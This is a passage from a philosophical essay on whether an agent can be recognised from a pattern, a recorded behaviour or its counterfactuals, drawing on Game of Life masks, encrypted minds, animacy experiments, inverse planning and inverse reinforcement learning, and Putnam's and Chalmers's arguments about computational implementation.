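D′ has to contain k, which makes it much longer to describe. Life takes 18 bits to describe within its family, and a random mask on a million cells adds about a million more. Anyone who has the masked law can also work out the mask by counting, then remove it and see the agent. A cell and its neighbours can have 2⁹ = 512 arrangements, and under Life the cell is live at the next step after 140 of them. Under the masked law, it is live after 140 of them if k has a 0 at that cell and after 372 if k has a 1.

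The mask can instead come from a good cryptographic random-number generator, which can expand a 128-bit seed into a million bits that no practical test can distinguish from coin tosses. K(a ⊕ k) then exceeds K(a) by at most 128 bits plus the length of the generator's program, so the masked pattern is nearly as simple as the original. The law D′ also has a short description. But ordinary compression programs could not shorten the masked pattern, and someone with only the pattern would need about 10¹⁹ years to try all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible seeds at a trillion per second.

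### Minds under encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption, discovered by the cryptographer Craig Gentry, hides a computation much better than a mask that anyone can read off the law. It lets a computer run any program on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer without having the decryption key. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson imagined encrypting a simulation of someone's brain this way and hiding the only key in another galaxy. To anyone without the key, the computer would seem to be just turning random-looking strings into other random-looking strings. He asked whether it would still be producing that person's consciousness.

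In a post on the forum LessWrong, jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that it probably would. The argument assumes that an unencrypted program can be conscious. It then goes in small steps:

- If the key is next to the computer, encryption is only one more layer between the program and the hardware, like a virtual machine.
- Moving the key one centimetre further away makes no difference, so by repetition neither does moving it a light year away.
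- Destroying the key at that distance makes no difference either, because nothing that happens so far away can affect the computer at the time.

One reader replied that consciousness was a distraction and that a simulated robot that senses and reasons about its simulated surroundings would raise the same problem. Put this way, the question is about agents. Another reader said that seeing a brain's inputs and outputs, and noticing when it returns to a similar state, helps an observer understand it. An observer without the key can do neither, because under encryption the robot, its surroundings and everything that passes between them look like random bits.

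This is bad news for anyone who hopes that knowing the law is enough to find agents. The observer has the complete state of the computer and the complete law by which it runs, and still can't find the robot in any feasible time. (This assumes that the encryption is secure, which experts generally believe but nobody has proved.)

jessicata goes further and argues that facts about the encrypted mind put pressure on physics itself. If nobody can efficiently compute them from the physical state, then either minds go beyond reality, or reality has more computing power or more information than physics describes. Several readers disagreed. J Bostock saw no reason why knowing the physical state of a brain should make its contents easy to compute. Another reader gave the example of a rainbow. The state of the air and the light fixes how the rainbow looks, even if nobody could calculate its appearance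 from that state in a reasonable time. For agents, at least, this reply seems right. The state and the law can settle whether a robot is there even if no observer will ever find out.

Another worry is that disguises make agents too common. A mask as long as the pattern can turn any pattern into any other, and one reader asked whether every string of bits therefore encodes every possible mind. jessicata points out that almost all *short* keys would decrypt to noise. Suppose that as many as 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns on a grid of 10,000 cells contained agents, and that a wrong key gives an effectively random pattern. With 2¹²⁸ possible keys, the chance that any wrong key reveals an agent is below 2⁻⁴⁸⁷², so an agent that appears under a short key is almost certainly not an accident of decoding.

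Someone can, however, put two agents there on purpose. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (Wegloop and Vach, 2020) demonstrates this with a toy scheme that is insecure but easy to check. The key is a prime number. The scheme encrypts a bit by adding a multiple of the key, and decrypts by dividing by the key and taking the remainder. The number 10 decrypts to 1 with the key 3 and to 0 with the key 5, while 6 does the reverse. With either key, 15 decrypts to 0 and 16 to 1. One list of such numbers can therefore encrypt two different messages.

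Computing on the list processes both messages at once. Multiplying two numbers carries out a logical AND, so 10 × 6 = 60 gives 0 with either key, which is correct because each message has one 1 and one 0. The same run of the same program can therefore simulate a person's response to two different scenes, depending on the key. Wegloop and Vach conclude that behaviour can't determine experience, since one run would then have two incompatible experiences. They consider whether the run could have both, but fear that this would give nearly every physical process many experiences.

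For agents, it seems fine to say that the run contains both. The remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 are separate pieces of information about a number, so the list can carry two messages, and whoever writes it has to know both. Not every divisor yields a message. Dividing 6 and 10 by 7, for example, leaves 6 and 3, which aren't bits.

### The argument, premise by premise

The masked law gives a fairly tight argument that being an agent is not a property of the momentary pattern. It has five premises:

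1. Under Life, some state a contains an agent.
2. Under Life, a random scatter of cells on a grid of that size almost never contains one.
3. If coin tosses decide k, then a ⊕ k is a random scatter.
4. Under D′, a ⊕ k behaves exactly as a does under Life, and would respond to any change exactly as a would, apart from the mask.
5. If two systems match in this way, either both contain an agent or neither does.

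It follows from 1, 4 and 5 that a ⊕ k contains an agent under D′, and from 2 and 3 that it almost certainly doesn't contain one under Life. The pattern is the same in both cases, so the pattern alone can't determine whether it contains an agent.

Premises 3 and 4 are mathematics. Someone who doubts that anything in Life could be an agent can run the argument with a detailed digital simulation of an animal instead, provided they accept that such a simulation could contain an agent. Most of the disagreement will be about premise 5. Even if an agent needs a body with its parts in the right places, a mask preserves those places, because every cell stays where it was and still affects only its neighbours. Homomorphic encryption may well scramble them. To reject premise 5 for masks, one would have to say that whether a cell is live or dead matters apart from anything the cell does. That is hard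 to believe of Life, where "live" and "dead" are just names for two values.

If acting requires that something happens, no pattern, however elaborate, is an agent under the frozen law, because that law never changes anything. The masked law shows that no pattern is too disorderly to be an agent. For any scatter r, the mask k = a ⊕ r yields a law under which r does whatever a did.

### Do contrived laws count?

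This will seem like cheating to many people, partly because the mask can put the agent into the law. If k = a, a blank grid behaves under D′ as the agent's state does under Life. It would be odd to say that the blank grid contains the agent's plan when only the law does. But if someone chooses k by tossing coins before anyone has thought of a, the mask can't contain the plan. Then k and a ⊕ k are each noise, and only the two together determine the agent.

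A second complaint is that no natural world would have a different rule for every cell. This is fair, but it doesn't apply to HighLife, which has one simple rule for all cells. According to LifeWiki's *HighLife/Snippet*, Conway remarked that HighLife was really the game he should have found. Some masks also give simple laws. If k is all 1s, masking turns a pattern into its photographic negative, and the masked version of Life is B0123478/S01234678, which belongs to the same family as Life. The negative of a glider travels forever under this law but dies within two steps under Life.

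Agency still depends on the law even if one goes further and insists that only the actual laws of nature count, which is the earlier reply that everyone lives under the same physics. Similarly, a suitcase would weigh less on the Moon, even though people who never leave the Earth can treat weight as a property of the suitcase alone without ever going wrong.

The objection is partly right, because a pattern can be excellent evidence when the law is fixed and known. Someone who knows that a grid follows B3/S23 can tell from a glider's five cells, on an otherwise empty grid, that they will travel. Even someone who doesn't know the law could learn from long experience which shapes travel and which fall apart, without first solving the harder problem of inferring the law from data. This knowledge would be reliable as long as the law stayed the same. If HighLife replaced Life, predictions about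 gliders would still come true, but a twelve-cell pattern that had always ended as eight blinkers would start copying itself.

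## Can an agent be recognised from its recorded behaviour?

A recorded history contains the order of events, which a single pattern does not. People attribute a lot of meaning to that order, even when they are watching only moving pieces of cardboard.

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around near a rectangle. Part of the rectangle opens and closes like a door. They had made the film by moving cardboard shapes a little between exposures. They asked a first group of 34 women to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". The others saw living beings, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 told a connected story.

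Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 viewers to interpret the movements as the actions of people, and their answers were surprisingly similar. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, and 33 wrote that the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear. Heider and Simmel link these answers to details of the motion. For instance, viewers think the large triangle wins the fight because it hits more often, drives the small triangle back and keeps hitting it after it has stopped moving.

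The third group, of 44 people, saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the disc comes to a jail to kill the large triangle, and in another, two parents argue over a child. Every frame of the reversed film is also in the original, so a detector that scores frames one at a time would give each frame the same score in both films.

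Heider and Simmel studied what causes the impression, and they say explicitly that they weren't testing whether it is correct. As a test for agents, the impression failed badly here, because cardboard has no goals. The viewers may still have picked up something real, since two people with goals had arranged every movement. Heider and Simmel use words like "fight" and "chase" in their own list of scenes, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. This is close to Dennett's reason for adopting the intentional stance.

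### Wolves, sheep and leashes

Later experiments replaced the stories with a task that is easier to measure. Scholl and Gao made displays in which one shape, the wolf, chases another, the sheep, among distracting shapes, and varied how far the wolf could stray from the direct path to the sheep. According to Yale Scientific, people easily notice and evade a wolf that heads almost straight for the sheep. A wolf that strays widely is hard to notice but unlikely to catch anything. A wolf that strays a moderate amount is the most dangerous because it gets steadily closer without attracting attention, which shows that people also miss goals that are there. When the shapes were arrowheads, people escaped more easily if the arrowheads pointed in the direction of travel than if they pointed sideways or at random.

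Parovel (2023) reviews many such studies in *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* and describes the impression of life as fast, automatic and irresistible. But finding a chase in a crowded display is slower. In *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, each extra object on the screen delayed the search for a chase about twice as much as a search for objects of the same colour. Perhaps the impression is automatic only once someone is looking at the right pair of shapes.

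Recognising an agent may also depend on what the viewer knows about physics. Tang, Xu and colleagues give the example of a dog on a leash that moves erratically while chasing a cat. People usually still see a chase, although laboratory studies had found that swerving and lines connecting the shapes weaken the impression. Tang and colleagues propose that viewers infer what is alive and take constraints such as the leash into account. If they are right, whether a crooked path is evidence for or against a chase can depend on whether there is a leash.

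In *AI & Agency*, a collection of short essays by Newman, Birhane and colleagues (2019), Jon Bowen thinks that people directly perceive a special kind of behaviour rather than infer goals. This behaviour adapts when something gets in its way. Direct perception would explain why agents are easier to recognise than to define. But a recording shows the behaviour adapting only if something did get in its way.

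### Working backwards from moves to goals

Planning starts with a goal and a description of the surroundings and works out what to do. In 2009, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum published a method that runs this in reverse, called inverse planning. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | moves, surroundings) ∝ P(moves | goal, surroundings) × P(goal)

Suppose a woman is equally likely to be going to a bakery on her left or a bank on her right, and that each of her steps is towards her destination nine times out of ten. If she takes three steps to the left, the odds in favour of the bakery rise from even to 729 to 1 (9³ = 729). If a fence blocks the way to the right, so that the only route to the bank also starts on the left, the same three steps leave the odds even.

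Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, credit Baker and his co-authors with showing that a computer can infer people's intentions in this way. But they point out that the method assumes there is an agent and infers only what it wants. Their own method also infers whether there is an agent.

### Devices against agents

Orseau and colleagues compare two ways of explaining the same record of inputs x and outputs y. One explanation describes the system as a device, a rule d that gives the probability of each output from what has happened so far. Nobody knows the right rule in advance, so they average over many rules, each with a weight w_d:

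M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

The other explanation describes the system as an agent with a reward function u, which assigns a value to outcomes. Given u and a model of the surroundings, a computer can work out the best move at every step. The agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Averaging over all values of ε from 0 to 1 gives the probability π_u(y | x) of the record under that goal, and averaging over the goals gives

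M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x)

If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule makes the probability of an agent M_g / (M_d + M_g).

One test of this uses a triangle that an experimenter can steer through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent in this world wants to reach one of the balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With four moves and six kinds of cell, a device can face 24 situations. Assigning one move to each situation gives 4²⁴, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, possible devices.

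The device explanation has a relatively high likelihood when the triangle always makes the same move in the same situation. Each situation that occurs n times, always with the same move, contributes a factor of 6/((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)) to the likelihood. For example, a triangle that takes 25 steps around a block of four empty cells meets only four situations, three of them six times and one of them seven times. The likelihood is 1/84 × 1/84 × 1/84 × 1/120, or about 1 in 71 million, which is much higher than the chance of guessing all 25 moves at random, about 1 in 10¹⁵.

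Orseau and colleagues report negative log likelihoods, −ln P, so smaller numbers mean a better explanation. A difference of 1 is a factor of about 2.7 in likelihood. The last column follows from the other two by Bayes' rule.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
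| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon (36 would do) | 83.53 | 72.04 | 0.99999 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | about 9 × 10⁻¹² |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | almost 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

(For the wall-follower, the paper itself gives about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which doesn't fit its own likelihoods.)

Most of these results look sensible. The clumsy route to the blue balloon is even better evidence of an agent than the perfect route to the magenta one, because the clumsy route is longer and the blue balloon is hard to reach.

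The method can assign high confidence to an explanation that fits worse than random guessing. In the random run, assigning each move a probability of one in four would score 138.63, which is better than either explanation. But the method compares only those two, so it classifies the triangle as a device with 92% confidence.

In the run with two targets, the result depends heavily on which goals the observer considers. Baker and his co-authors had noted that people often change their goals. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the agent switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. Without goal switching, the agent explanation scores 92.14 and the probability of an agent falls to about one in a trillion.

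The experimenter controlled the triangle, which raises the same difficulty as the cardboard shapes. The method classifies a route, but it doesn't show whether the thing following that route is an agent or whether someone is moving it.

### Best moves depend on the map

Besides the recorded moves and inputs, the method needs information about the environment, including the parts that the triangle never visited. This is because whether a move was best depends on where the other moves would have led.

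The formula for π_u makes this easy to check. Let T be the number of moves and B the number of them that are best for the goal. If there is always exactly one best move out of four, then

π_u = (1/3)^(T − B) × 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, B)

where C(T, B) is the number of ways to choose B moves out of T. Ten moves that are all best have a likelihood of 1/11. If the map changes so that five of them are wrong, the likelihood is 1/(243 × 11 × 252) = 1/673,596.

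Suppose the triangle moves right ten times along a row of empty cells, towards a balloon further along the row, and that this balloon is the only goal under consideration. The device explanation has a likelihood of 6/(11 × 12 × 13) = 1/286, so the probability of an agent is 96%. Now suppose a wall stands just in front of the balloon, beyond the cells the triangle reaches, and the only way round it starts at a side passage after the fifth cell. The triangle's last five moves now take it past this passage. It makes the same moves and faces the same cells as before, but the probability of an agent falls to 0.04%.

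So the observer needs the law that governs the triangle's surroundings as well as a recording of the system. Orseau and colleagues allow for an uncertain environment by averaging over several candidate environments, but someone has to supply them. The method doesn't need the law that governs the triangle's insides. An experimenter could also change the map and see whether the triangle changes its route, an idea that *Discovering Agents* develops, but nobody can do this to a finished recording.

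### Many rewards for one behaviour

Even with a complete map, behaviour rarely fixes the goal. Researchers call the task of finding a reward function from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning, and its ambiguity has been familiar since a paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. The simplest case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every possible behaviour optimal. Doubling all rewards also changes nothing about which behaviour is best. Nor does adding the same amount k to the reward at every step, at least if the task never ends. If each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, this adds k/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

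Doubling and adding are harmless because they don't change what the agent prefers. But quite different goals can also lead to the same moves. In the run with two targets, the triangle moves away from the magenta balloon from steps 3 to 19, and during those steps the method can't identify which of the other three the triangle wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe two responses to the ambiguity in inferring a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell chose the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This gives an answer, but the preference for a large margin comes from the researcher, not the data. Amin and Singh later showed that an observer can resolve the harmful part of the ambiguity by watching the agent under every possible law of its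 surroundings, but only if the agent behaves optimally.

### Goals and mistakes

People don't behave optimally, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that this creates a worse ambiguity. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy π and looks for a pair with p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arose. Many pairs still fit:

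- The person wants nothing (R = 0), and the planner produces π whatever the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets the negative of that reward, and the planner takes the lowest immediate reward.

Every pair (p, R) also has an opposite, (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so a triangle that goes straight to a balloon may want to reach it and be good at planning, or want to avoid it and be perfectly bad at planning.

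Preferring the simplest pair, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, does not solve the problem. A short program can compute π from any pair that fits, by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be simpler than π by more than a constant. The three pairs in the list are also easy to construct from π, so their complexity is within a constant of this minimum. The opposite of a pair is almost as simple as the pair itself, because it adds only two minus signs.

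A pair that most people would find reasonable is probably more complex. It has to specify, for example, how much seeing an irrelevant number changes the price people will pay, and why this seems to affect chocolate more than wine. Armstrong and Mindermann call the claim of greater complexity a conjecture and argue for it informally, partly from how much judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. Their conclusion doesn't depend on the whole conjecture. Even if the shortest program for π does work by planning towards a person's real goals, the reasonable pair can at best be as simple as the absurd ones, up to a constant.

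The ambiguity also appears in the formula from "Agents and Devices". Suppose a triangle can move only left or right along a corridor with a balloon at each end. If it moves right ten times, every move is the best one for reaching the right balloon, and the likelihood of those moves under that goal is 1/11. Every move is wrong for reaching the left balloon, yet the likelihood under that goal is also 1/11, because there is only one way to be wrong at each step and the formula counts a triangle that always errs as no less likely than one that never does. With four possible moves, the likelihood under the left goal falls to 1/649,539, but only because there are three ways to be wrong at each step.

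Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about one another's goals must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. No amount of observation can supply these assumptions. This limit applies to the laws that generate behaviour as well as to recordings of it, because an observer who knew how someone would act in every possible situation would still need assumptions to work out what they want. It also applies to judging whether there is an agent at all, since a planner that does the same thing regardless of the reward is a device rather than an agent.

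### A goal for every deterministic policy

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) base a theorem on a version of what seems like a trick, rewarding a system for doing exactly what it does. They represent a system by its policy, which gives the probabilities of its next action after any sequence of inputs and actions. They pair it with an environment that responds to actions with sensor values and sometimes with a success that the system can't observe. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher chance of succeeding at least once, and uniquely optimal if every other policy has a lower chance.

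The theorem says that a policy is deterministic exactly when it is uniquely optimal for some environment of this kind.

For every deterministic policy π, there is an environment in which only π is certain to succeed eventually. This environment produces sensor values at random and compares each action with the one π would take. As long as the actions match, each step brings success with a probability of one half. After the first mismatch, success is impossible, a condition McGregor and colleagues call "doom". Any other policy departs from π after some sequence of sensor values, and this sequence has some chance of occurring before the first success, so that policy's chance of succeeding is below 1.

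Conversely, a policy that at some point tosses a coin to go left or right isn't uniquely optimal. Its chance of success is the average of the chances it would have if it always went left at that point and if it always went right, so one of these must do at least as well as the coin.

This makes it hard to draw a sharp line between agents and devices. The triangle that turns at walls has a goal for which its policy is the only optimal one, and by the same construction, so does a lectern that never moves. An animal that chooses at random between two equally short routes to food has no such goal, although it seems a better candidate for an agent. Requiring only that a policy be optimal, rather than uniquely optimal, doesn't help, because every policy is optimal in the doom environment. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" in the companion paper, *Formalising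 the intentional stance 1*, and name the work of Orseau and colleagues as an approach that would have to overcome it.

The theorem assumes that the observer can choose both the goal and the world that the system supposedly believes it is in. Orseau and colleagues allowed only four goals and a fixed map, so the theorem doesn't affect their results on the grid. It matters if someone wants to use their method without listing the goals beforehand.

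### Charging for complicated goals

One answer is to give complicated goals less weight. Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting each device by 2 to the power −ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits, and doing something similar for goals. A table for the wall-follower needs two bits for each of its 24 situations, or 48 bits. A goal of following that table exactly must contain the table, so it can't be much shorter. When a route leads straight to one of four balloons, naming that balloon as the goal takes only two bits.

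On this view, a system is more of an agent the more bits are saved by describing its behaviour in terms of a goal instead of a mechanism. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat near the borderline, because "keep the room at this temperature" is about as short as "if it's too cold, start heating". The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme, because a mechanical description of it is a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

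This seems the right reply to the theorem, but it makes the line between agents and devices depend on what the observer leaves out when measuring an explanation's length. The agent explanation has an advantage only because its length doesn't include the program that does the planning. If that program is c bits long, any goal of ℓ bits can be rewritten as a device of ℓ + c bits, which contains both the goal and the planning program. The device explanation therefore always has at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability of the agent explanation, so the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2ᶜ to 1, however long anyone watches.

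Penalising devices for running time as well as length creates the opposite problem. Agents' planning would still carry no penalty, and Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty in bits for each goal, which is reasonable but is also a choice. A simplicity prior works here only because they have already fixed how agents plan. If the planner can vary too, Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs of planner and reward return.

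McGregor and colleagues admit that it isn't useful to explain a real system by saying that it believes it must do exactly what it does. They suspect that limits on memory and computation may help identify more natural goals. Such limits change the theorem. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether she has already passed the first. If she always turns off, she leaves too early, and if she never does, she misses both exits. If she turns off with probability q at each exit, she succeeds with probability q(1 − q), which is highest when q = 1/2. A random policy can therefore be uniquely optimal among policies that don't use memory.

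### A lookup table in place of a planner

All these methods treat the system as a box with inputs and outputs. The box might contain a program that steers the triangle by searching a map for the shortest route. We could make a table listing the move this program would make for every sequence of inputs it could receive. A machine that only looks up moves in the table would behave exactly as the program does, for as many steps as the table covers. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block used such a machine to argue that intelligent behaviour isn't enough for intelligence.

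No method that uses only inputs, outputs and the map can distinguish the table from the planner, even with every possible recording of both. On Dennett's view, the table has beliefs and desires in the same sense as the planner, because treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour just as well, so being unable to distinguish them isn't a failure. Others will say that the table doesn't pursue anything and that the planning happened when someone filled it in. Defining an agent as something that acts towards a goal doesn't settle this, because it leaves open whether the planning must happen during the action.

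The table is less of a worry in practice because it would have to be so large. The triangle can face six kinds of cell, and the clumsy route to the blue balloon takes 66 steps, with one input at each. A table for every sequence of up to 66 inputs would need about 3 × 10⁵¹ entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Anything of ordinary size that responds well to so many different sequences must be using a shorter rule.

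The shorter rule need not be a planner, though. AlphaGo's policy network plays at a high level without searching ahead, and Orseau and colleagues describe it as entirely reactive. A program could also make a few guesses about the world, adjust its plan slightly to suit them, discard the guesses and repeat the process. It would arrive at good plans without ever storing an overall picture of the world, so inspecting its memory would not reveal one.

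Response times can reveal more about how a system works inside. McGregor and colleagues note that someone who believes a jar holds seven biscuits need not also believe that this number squared is 49. Their policies can't represent this difference, and they think that explaining a system's delays and errors would require a model of how it processes information. A search program may well take longer to find a complicated detour than a direct route, while a lookup table could answer equally fast every time. If a recording includes response times, longer delays for complicated routes are decent evidence of a search, but not proof, because whoever writes the table can include the delays.

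A single recording gives even less information about the table. A run of 66 steps uses at most 66 of the table's entries, and the recording would be the same if the others were blank.

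## Does it matter what the system would have done otherwise?

A lookup table with every entry filled in and one with its unused entries left blank can behave identically and differ only in what they would have done with other inputs. Similarly, two laws can produce the same history forever but differ in what they would have produced under other conditions.

### Two laws, one history

Law A applies four steps of the Game of Life as a single step. Law B moves the contents of every cell one place down and one to the right. Four steps of Life move a glider on an empty grid in the same way, so the glider has the same history under both laws.

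Now put a block in its path, a square of four live cells that never changes in Life if nothing touches it:

```
start              law A, one step    law B, one step
. # . . . . .      . . . . . . .      . . . . . . .
. . # . . . .      . . # . . . .      . . # . . . .
# # # . . . .      . . . # . . .      . . . # . . .
. . . . . . .      . # . . . . .      . # # # . . .
. . . . # # .      . . . . . # .      . . . . . . .
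. . . . # # .      . . . # . # .      . . . . . # #
. . . . . . .      . . . . . . .      . . . . . # #
```

Under A, the glider and the block collide. They leave six scattered cells after one step and an empty grid after two. Under B, they move at the same speed and never meet.

A complete recording of the lone glider wouldn't show which of these would have happened, or even why the glider travels. Under A it travels because of its shape, while under B everything travels, including noise. The glider's cells give rise to one another in the same way under all 256 laws that share its step-by-step history, but in different ways under A and B.

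Philosophers disagree about whether two whole universes could differ in this way. Chen (2023), in *Laws of Physics*, separates Humeans, who think that laws merely describe what happens, from non-Humeans, most of whom think that laws govern it. In David Lewis's Humean theory, laws are efficient summaries of the whole history of the universe. If a lone glider were all that ever existed, a follower of Lewis would have to say that there is only one such universe and that its law is the better summary, presumably B. A non-Humean can accept two universes with the same history but different laws. This dispute matters less for animals and machines, because even a Humean can learn from the rest of the universe what they would have done in other circumstances.

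### Reading a traffic light into a rock

Most of the debate about unrealised possibilities concerns computation. A finite automaton is a list of states with a rule that says which state follows which. For example, the controller of a simple traffic light goes from green to amber, from amber to red, and from red back to green. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every automaton of this kind. His recipe makes a rock into a traffic light controller:

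1. Watch the rock for six minutes. Let s₁ be the collection of all the exact physical states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the collection for the second minute, and so on up to s₆.
2. Check that these collections don't overlap. Putnam argues that they don't, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same state twice.
3. Define "green" as being in s₁ or s₄, "amber" as being in s₂ or s₅, and "red" as being in s₃ or s₆.

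During the six minutes, the rock goes from green to amber to red and back to green, just as the controller does. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, however many states it has. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, the rock would have one.

Putnam makes a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs. An object must respond to its inputs as the automaton would, but he argues that any object that does so implements the automaton, whatever its inner organisation. A lookup table would then implement the planner it imitates.

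In the popular version of the argument, from *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in its molecules' movements has the same structure as the program. He concedes that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection is that nothing is a computer in itself, because an observer always has to assign symbols to its physical states.

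### States that never occurred

David Chalmers (1996) argued in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that an object doesn't implement an automaton just by going through the right states. If the automaton's green state leads to amber, for example, the object must go to amber whenever it is in the green state, however it got there.

One reason the rock fails this requirement is that its actual transitions are unreliable. Slightly different weather would have sent it into other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms up in the morning sun but might not warm any further from the same temperature in the evening.

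The rock also has nothing that corresponds to transitions the automaton didn't make. Suppose the controller has a fourth state, "fault", which leads to red, and that no fault occurs in the six minutes. Putnam's recipe assigns no state of the rock to "fault", and there is no reason to think that any state we assigned to it would be followed by one assigned to red. Chalmers says that Putnam has matched only a trace of the automaton, the sequence of states in one run. Similarly, the lone glider under B goes through a trace of law A, but the grid doesn't implement A.

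Chalmers then shows how to repair the argument. The object needs a clock, which is any part that reliably runs through a sequence of states, and a dial, which is any part that stays in whatever state it is put in. A mark on a rock could serve as a dial.

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | green | amber | red | green |
| Dial at 2 | fault | red | green | amber |

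The dial stays at 1. If someone had started the clock with the dial at 2, the object would have been in the fault state and would then have gone to red, as the rule requires. All the necessary counterfactuals are therefore true, so anything with a dial and a clock that never stops implements every automaton without inputs. If the clock stopped, the last column would have no successor. Chalmers accepts this result and concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because they never branch.

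Adding inputs helps, but a machine can still count as implementing a computation it doesn't perform. Consider a machine that answers every number with 0, and another that tests whether the number is prime and then answers 0 either way. If the first machine has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, each sequence of inputs puts it in a different physical state. We can label each of these states with the state the prime tester would reach after the same inputs. The first machine therefore implements the second, although it never tests whether a number is prime. Chalmers finds this "quite counterintuitive" but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this type.

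His solution is to require each state to be a list of separate values, like the cells of a Life grid. He calls such a system a combinatorial-state automaton. Each value must correspond to a different region of the object, and every possible combination of values must lead to the right next combination. Relabelling no longer works, because the label on one region has to be right whatever the other regions are doing. An object could get around this requirement only if every region recorded what all the regions had been doing. With three regions, the records would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start.

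This answers Searle's wall example for practical purposes, but some triviality remains. Every object implements a one-state automaton, and many implement others nearly as simple. *Computation in Physical Systems* notes that some philosophers still find this too permissive, while *Does the solar system compute the laws of motion?* recommends accepting it. One object can also implement several complicated automata at once. Chalmers would expect a computer running two sufficiently advanced AI programs to have two minds. Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation allow such cases, and he sees them as a problem for the view that the right computation is enough for a mind.

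An observer can choose which of these automata to talk about. But Chalmers holds that whether the object implements a given one is an objective matter that depends on what its parts would do.

### How much work may the mapping do?

Another way to exclude the rock is to limit the complexity of the mapping from physical states to computational ones. For an electronic controller, the mapping can be a single line listing which wire has a high voltage when the light is green, amber or red. The same line works for six minutes or for a year. The rock needs a table with an entry for every minute, which for a year takes about 830,000 bits (525,600 entries at log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits each).

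If the rock's state reveals the time, a shorter mapping can read the time from it and run the controller's rule for that many steps. But this mapping contains the controller, and the rock supplies only the time. Similarly, a mapping from a wall's states to WordStar's would have to contain WordStar or a long list of what the program did.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millhouse, who judges patterns by the length of the program that interprets them, had already proposed judging computational mappings in this way in 2019. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini (2024) instead require that each physical state carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it stands for. The rock fails because we can tell from s₄, but not from "green" alone, that this is the second green phase. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero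 Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports that they also reject a construction inspired by Chalmers's automata on this ground. But a real controller slowly warms up, so we can also tell from its complete physical state which green phase it is in. Presumably the condition applies only to relevant quantities such as voltages, and then someone has to say which quantities are relevant.

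Limits on mappings can't replace the requirement about counterfactuals. A lone glider under B looks exactly like one under A, so the mapping between them is as simple as possible, but B has the wrong counterfactuals. A strict limit on the mapping's length would also disqualify an agent behind a random mask, because the mapping that reveals it is as long as the mask. That seems wrong, since the masked agent has all the right counterfactuals.

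### A machine with idle parts

The main argument against counterfactuals concerns consciousness. Tim Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, considers the theory that experiences such as a toothache are a matter of running the right program. He argues that someone who holds this theory can't accept all three of these claims:

1. Running a certain program on certain data is enough to produce a toothache.
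2. Nothing has a toothache unless it is performing a nontrivial computation.
3. What a system experiences during some period depends only on the physical activity in it during that period. Adding an inert object that doesn't interact with the system therefore changes nothing.

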